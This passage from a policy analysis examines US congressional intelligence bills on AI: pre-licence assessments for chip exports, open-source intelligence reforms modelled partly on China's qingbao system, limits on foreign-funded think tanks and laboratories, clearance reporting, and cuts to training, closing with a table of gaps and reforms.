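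The National Intelligence Council would prepare the report with the CIA, the NSA and others. The report would have to cover the recipient country's export controls, its dealings with China, the likely uses of the technology, and the risks if the goods were passed to someone else. For a licence, the agencies would also have to say how they would check that the buyer was keeping to the conditions. This requirement may be the most useful, because before the chips are shipped, the agencies would have to think about how to detect smuggling.

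If the agencies take 60 days to write a report on an application that arrives on 1 January, the department can't grant the licence before 31 May. Sellers would complain that a foreign competitor could fill the order first, and a buyer planning a data centre might not wait. The committee replies that one bad decision could weaken American advantages for years and that nobody can easily take the chips back.

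Capacity is a bigger problem, because the cuts left the council with few specialists. If every licence needed its own report, they could spend most of their time on routine sales to friendly countries, and officials might protect themselves by producing near-identical reports that nobody reads. A threshold, such as a minimum number of chips, would make the rule more workable.

The rule would also apply before the United States joined an AI agreement with a foreign government. An assessment of whether the other side could cheat would be valuable. But a 90-day wait could be very awkward in an emergency, and AI developers are now asking for international cooperation on a shorter timescale than arms controllers are used to.

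Another section would ban payments made to obtain national security licences. That would remove revenue as a reason to approve a sale. Neither the ban nor the 90-day rule would oblige the president to follow the assessment.

### Open sources and the Chinese example

Reforms to open-source intelligence are the cheapest, but Congress has a poor record of passing them. In 2025 the House included major reforms in its intelligence bill, but they didn't make it into the final law. Federal News Network describes this year's version as "another whack" at the problem.

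The House bill would make the Director of National Intelligence tell Congress what each agency spends on open-source intelligence and how many people work on it full-time. It would also promote sharing, begin a search for services that one agency could provide for all the others, and require an evaluation of AI tools. If five agencies are each paying for the same Chinese company records, this accounting would reveal it, and the savings from buying them once could pay for some staff who read Chinese.

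These modest steps concern management more than judgment. An agency could report an ample open-source budget and still have no one who can understand a technical report. A better argument for them is that Congress needs to see this work in the accounts to protect it. The House committee complains in general terms about how much spending is missing from the documents it receives, and only one part of the intelligence community has ever passed a financial audit without qualification.

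In 2021, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued for a more ambitious reform, a national centre for open-source science and technology intelligence modelled on China's system. China founded its central institute for scientific and technical information in 1956, and its ministries, provinces and armed forces run others. Their staff collect foreign papers, patents, standards and conference reports, then translate, index and analyse them for officials, laboratories and companies. This work is called *qingbao*, which can mean either "information" or "intelligence".

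Hannas and Chang argue that China, unlike the United States, turns first to open sources to follow foreign science. An American centre built on open sources would employ specialists who spend years reading a field's Chinese literature. They could publish much of their work, so professors and company engineers would correct it without needing a clearance. This is about the only reform here that would give assessments regular outside criticism.

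The Chinese example applies only partly to the American problem. China built its system largely to help its own scientists and factories catch up, and a factory that obtains a useful foreign method can tell whether it works. An American centre would estimate how good a rival is and what it will do next, which is harder to check. The size and long history of China's system also don't show that its analysts judge American AI correctly, and outsiders can't compare their forecasts with what happened.

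An official centre might also speed up the loss of its own sources, as American think tanks seem to have done in 2023. If it published a catalogue of revealing procurement notices, it would show Beijing which ones to remove. It could withhold the most sensitive findings, but the more it withheld, the more it would resemble the agencies it was meant to improve on. Congress hasn't created such a centre, and the public summary of the House bill doesn't propose one.

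### Measures that pull the other way

The same bills would shrink the pool of outside experts. The Senate bill would stop ODNI's management account from supporting analytic collaboration by non-profits that take money from foreign governments, except those of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Another provision covers research and advocacy groups that receive funds from foreign adversaries.

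The first part of the limit would bar paying for advice from a group that Beijing also funds, which few would oppose, but it would also cover a think tank with a grant from Japan or the Netherlands, two countries with a lot of expertise in chipmaking. The limit applies to a single account, for which the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill authorises $568 million plus a classified amount, so the CIA and NSA could still pay such groups from their own budgets. It would most affect ODNI, which is responsible for bringing the agencies' views together.

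The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence would bar intelligence funding for universities with ties to certain organisations linked to China. It would also withhold that funding from national laboratories unless they deny entry to foreigners from countries of concern, such as China, Russia and Iran. Spying on research is a real danger, and a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons has good reason to be careful about visitors.

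Both rules penalise institutions for contacts that may have nothing to do with the work in question. A university could lose a contract to analyse Chinese chips because its medical school has a partner in Shanghai. A laboratory might have to choose between intelligence money and a visiting Chinese physicist, and some would turn down the money. The agencies could get most of the protection by setting conditions on the project and the people in it. That takes more work than a ban, and it relies on security officers to notice when the conditions fail.

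A third restriction could affect testing. The Senate bill would extend the list of Chinese software that agencies must remove from national security systems to products from companies on several American blacklists. Z.ai, which made GLM-5.2, has been on one of those blacklists since January 2025. Keeping its products off working networks is sensible, but analysts would need a research exemption to run the model alongside secret evidence.

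The House bill would also enforce limits on the sensitive images that satellite companies with government contracts may release publicly. If officials read "sensitive" broadly, outside groups that count Chinese data centres could lose some of their evidence, and the agencies would lose a free check on their own counts.

A Senate demand for closer scrutiny of irregular access could complicate read-ins. The director would have to report every year for five years on interim clearances and other approvals that depart from the normal process. The first report would go back to 2017, break the approvals down by agency, level, length and justification, and include the status of each after six months.

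An official who expects to appear in that report may decide that a professor's opinion isn't worth the trouble. But Congress would be foolish to encourage exceptions and not count them. The figures could even help, since they might show that short-term access rarely goes wrong. Much will depend on whether the committee treats a high number as a scandal or as a sign that officials are following its advice.

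The Senate bill would also weaken some training. It confirms that the National Intelligence University will move to the Pentagon's National Defense University. The committee supports the move but lists basic matters that are still unsettled, such as who pays for staff and research, whether students can stay in their building for now, and whether ODNI's people may attend. It gives the two sides 90 days after the bill becomes law to agree. A merger might save money, but a military university may spend less time studying commercial AI.

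A less noticed section ends ODNI's Foreign Languages Program and its framework for cross-disciplinary training. Individual agencies also teach languages, so this won't necessarily leave any of them without Chinese speakers. Cross-disciplinary training is still an odd thing to cut, because it is supposed to produce the analysts in shortest supply.

### The gaps and the reforms

CAISI and the AI Action Plan have changed more so far than anything Congress has passed. The Senate committee's proposals on access could do the most to help agencies judge hidden programs, but they are only the committee's opinion unless they are turned into an order.

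| Gap | Main reform | Status in early December 2026 | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the job of explaining a new foreign model | CAISI; Fist's team at NIST | CAISI is working, with few staff | Unreleased models, and independence from the White House |
| Foreign commercial AI has low priority | AI Action Plan; SCSP's center | Plan in force since July 2025; center only proposed | Whether judgments have improved |
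| Nobody compares both countries' best work | SCSP's yearly net assessments | Proposed | Access to American companies' internal models |
| Too few people have trained a frontier model | Sasse fellowship | In the Senate bill | Pay, and the loss of fellows to companies |
| Outside experts can't see secret evidence | Faster clearances and one-time read-ins | The Senate committee's opinion, without an order to grant them | Conflicts of interest |
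| Former staff lose their access | Keeping inactive clearances alive | The 2026 act ordered a study | Any actual change in the rules |
| Agencies and companies share too little | NSA pilot and test-bed | In the Senate bill; the House would also expand the NSA's center | Staff without clearances, and customers' privacy |
| Chip exports lack a timely assessment | Report 90 days before a licence | In the Senate bill | Too few analysts to write the reports |
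| Open-source work is weak and hard to see | Budget and staffing figures; a national centre | Figures in the House bill; centre only proposed | China's closing of its sources |
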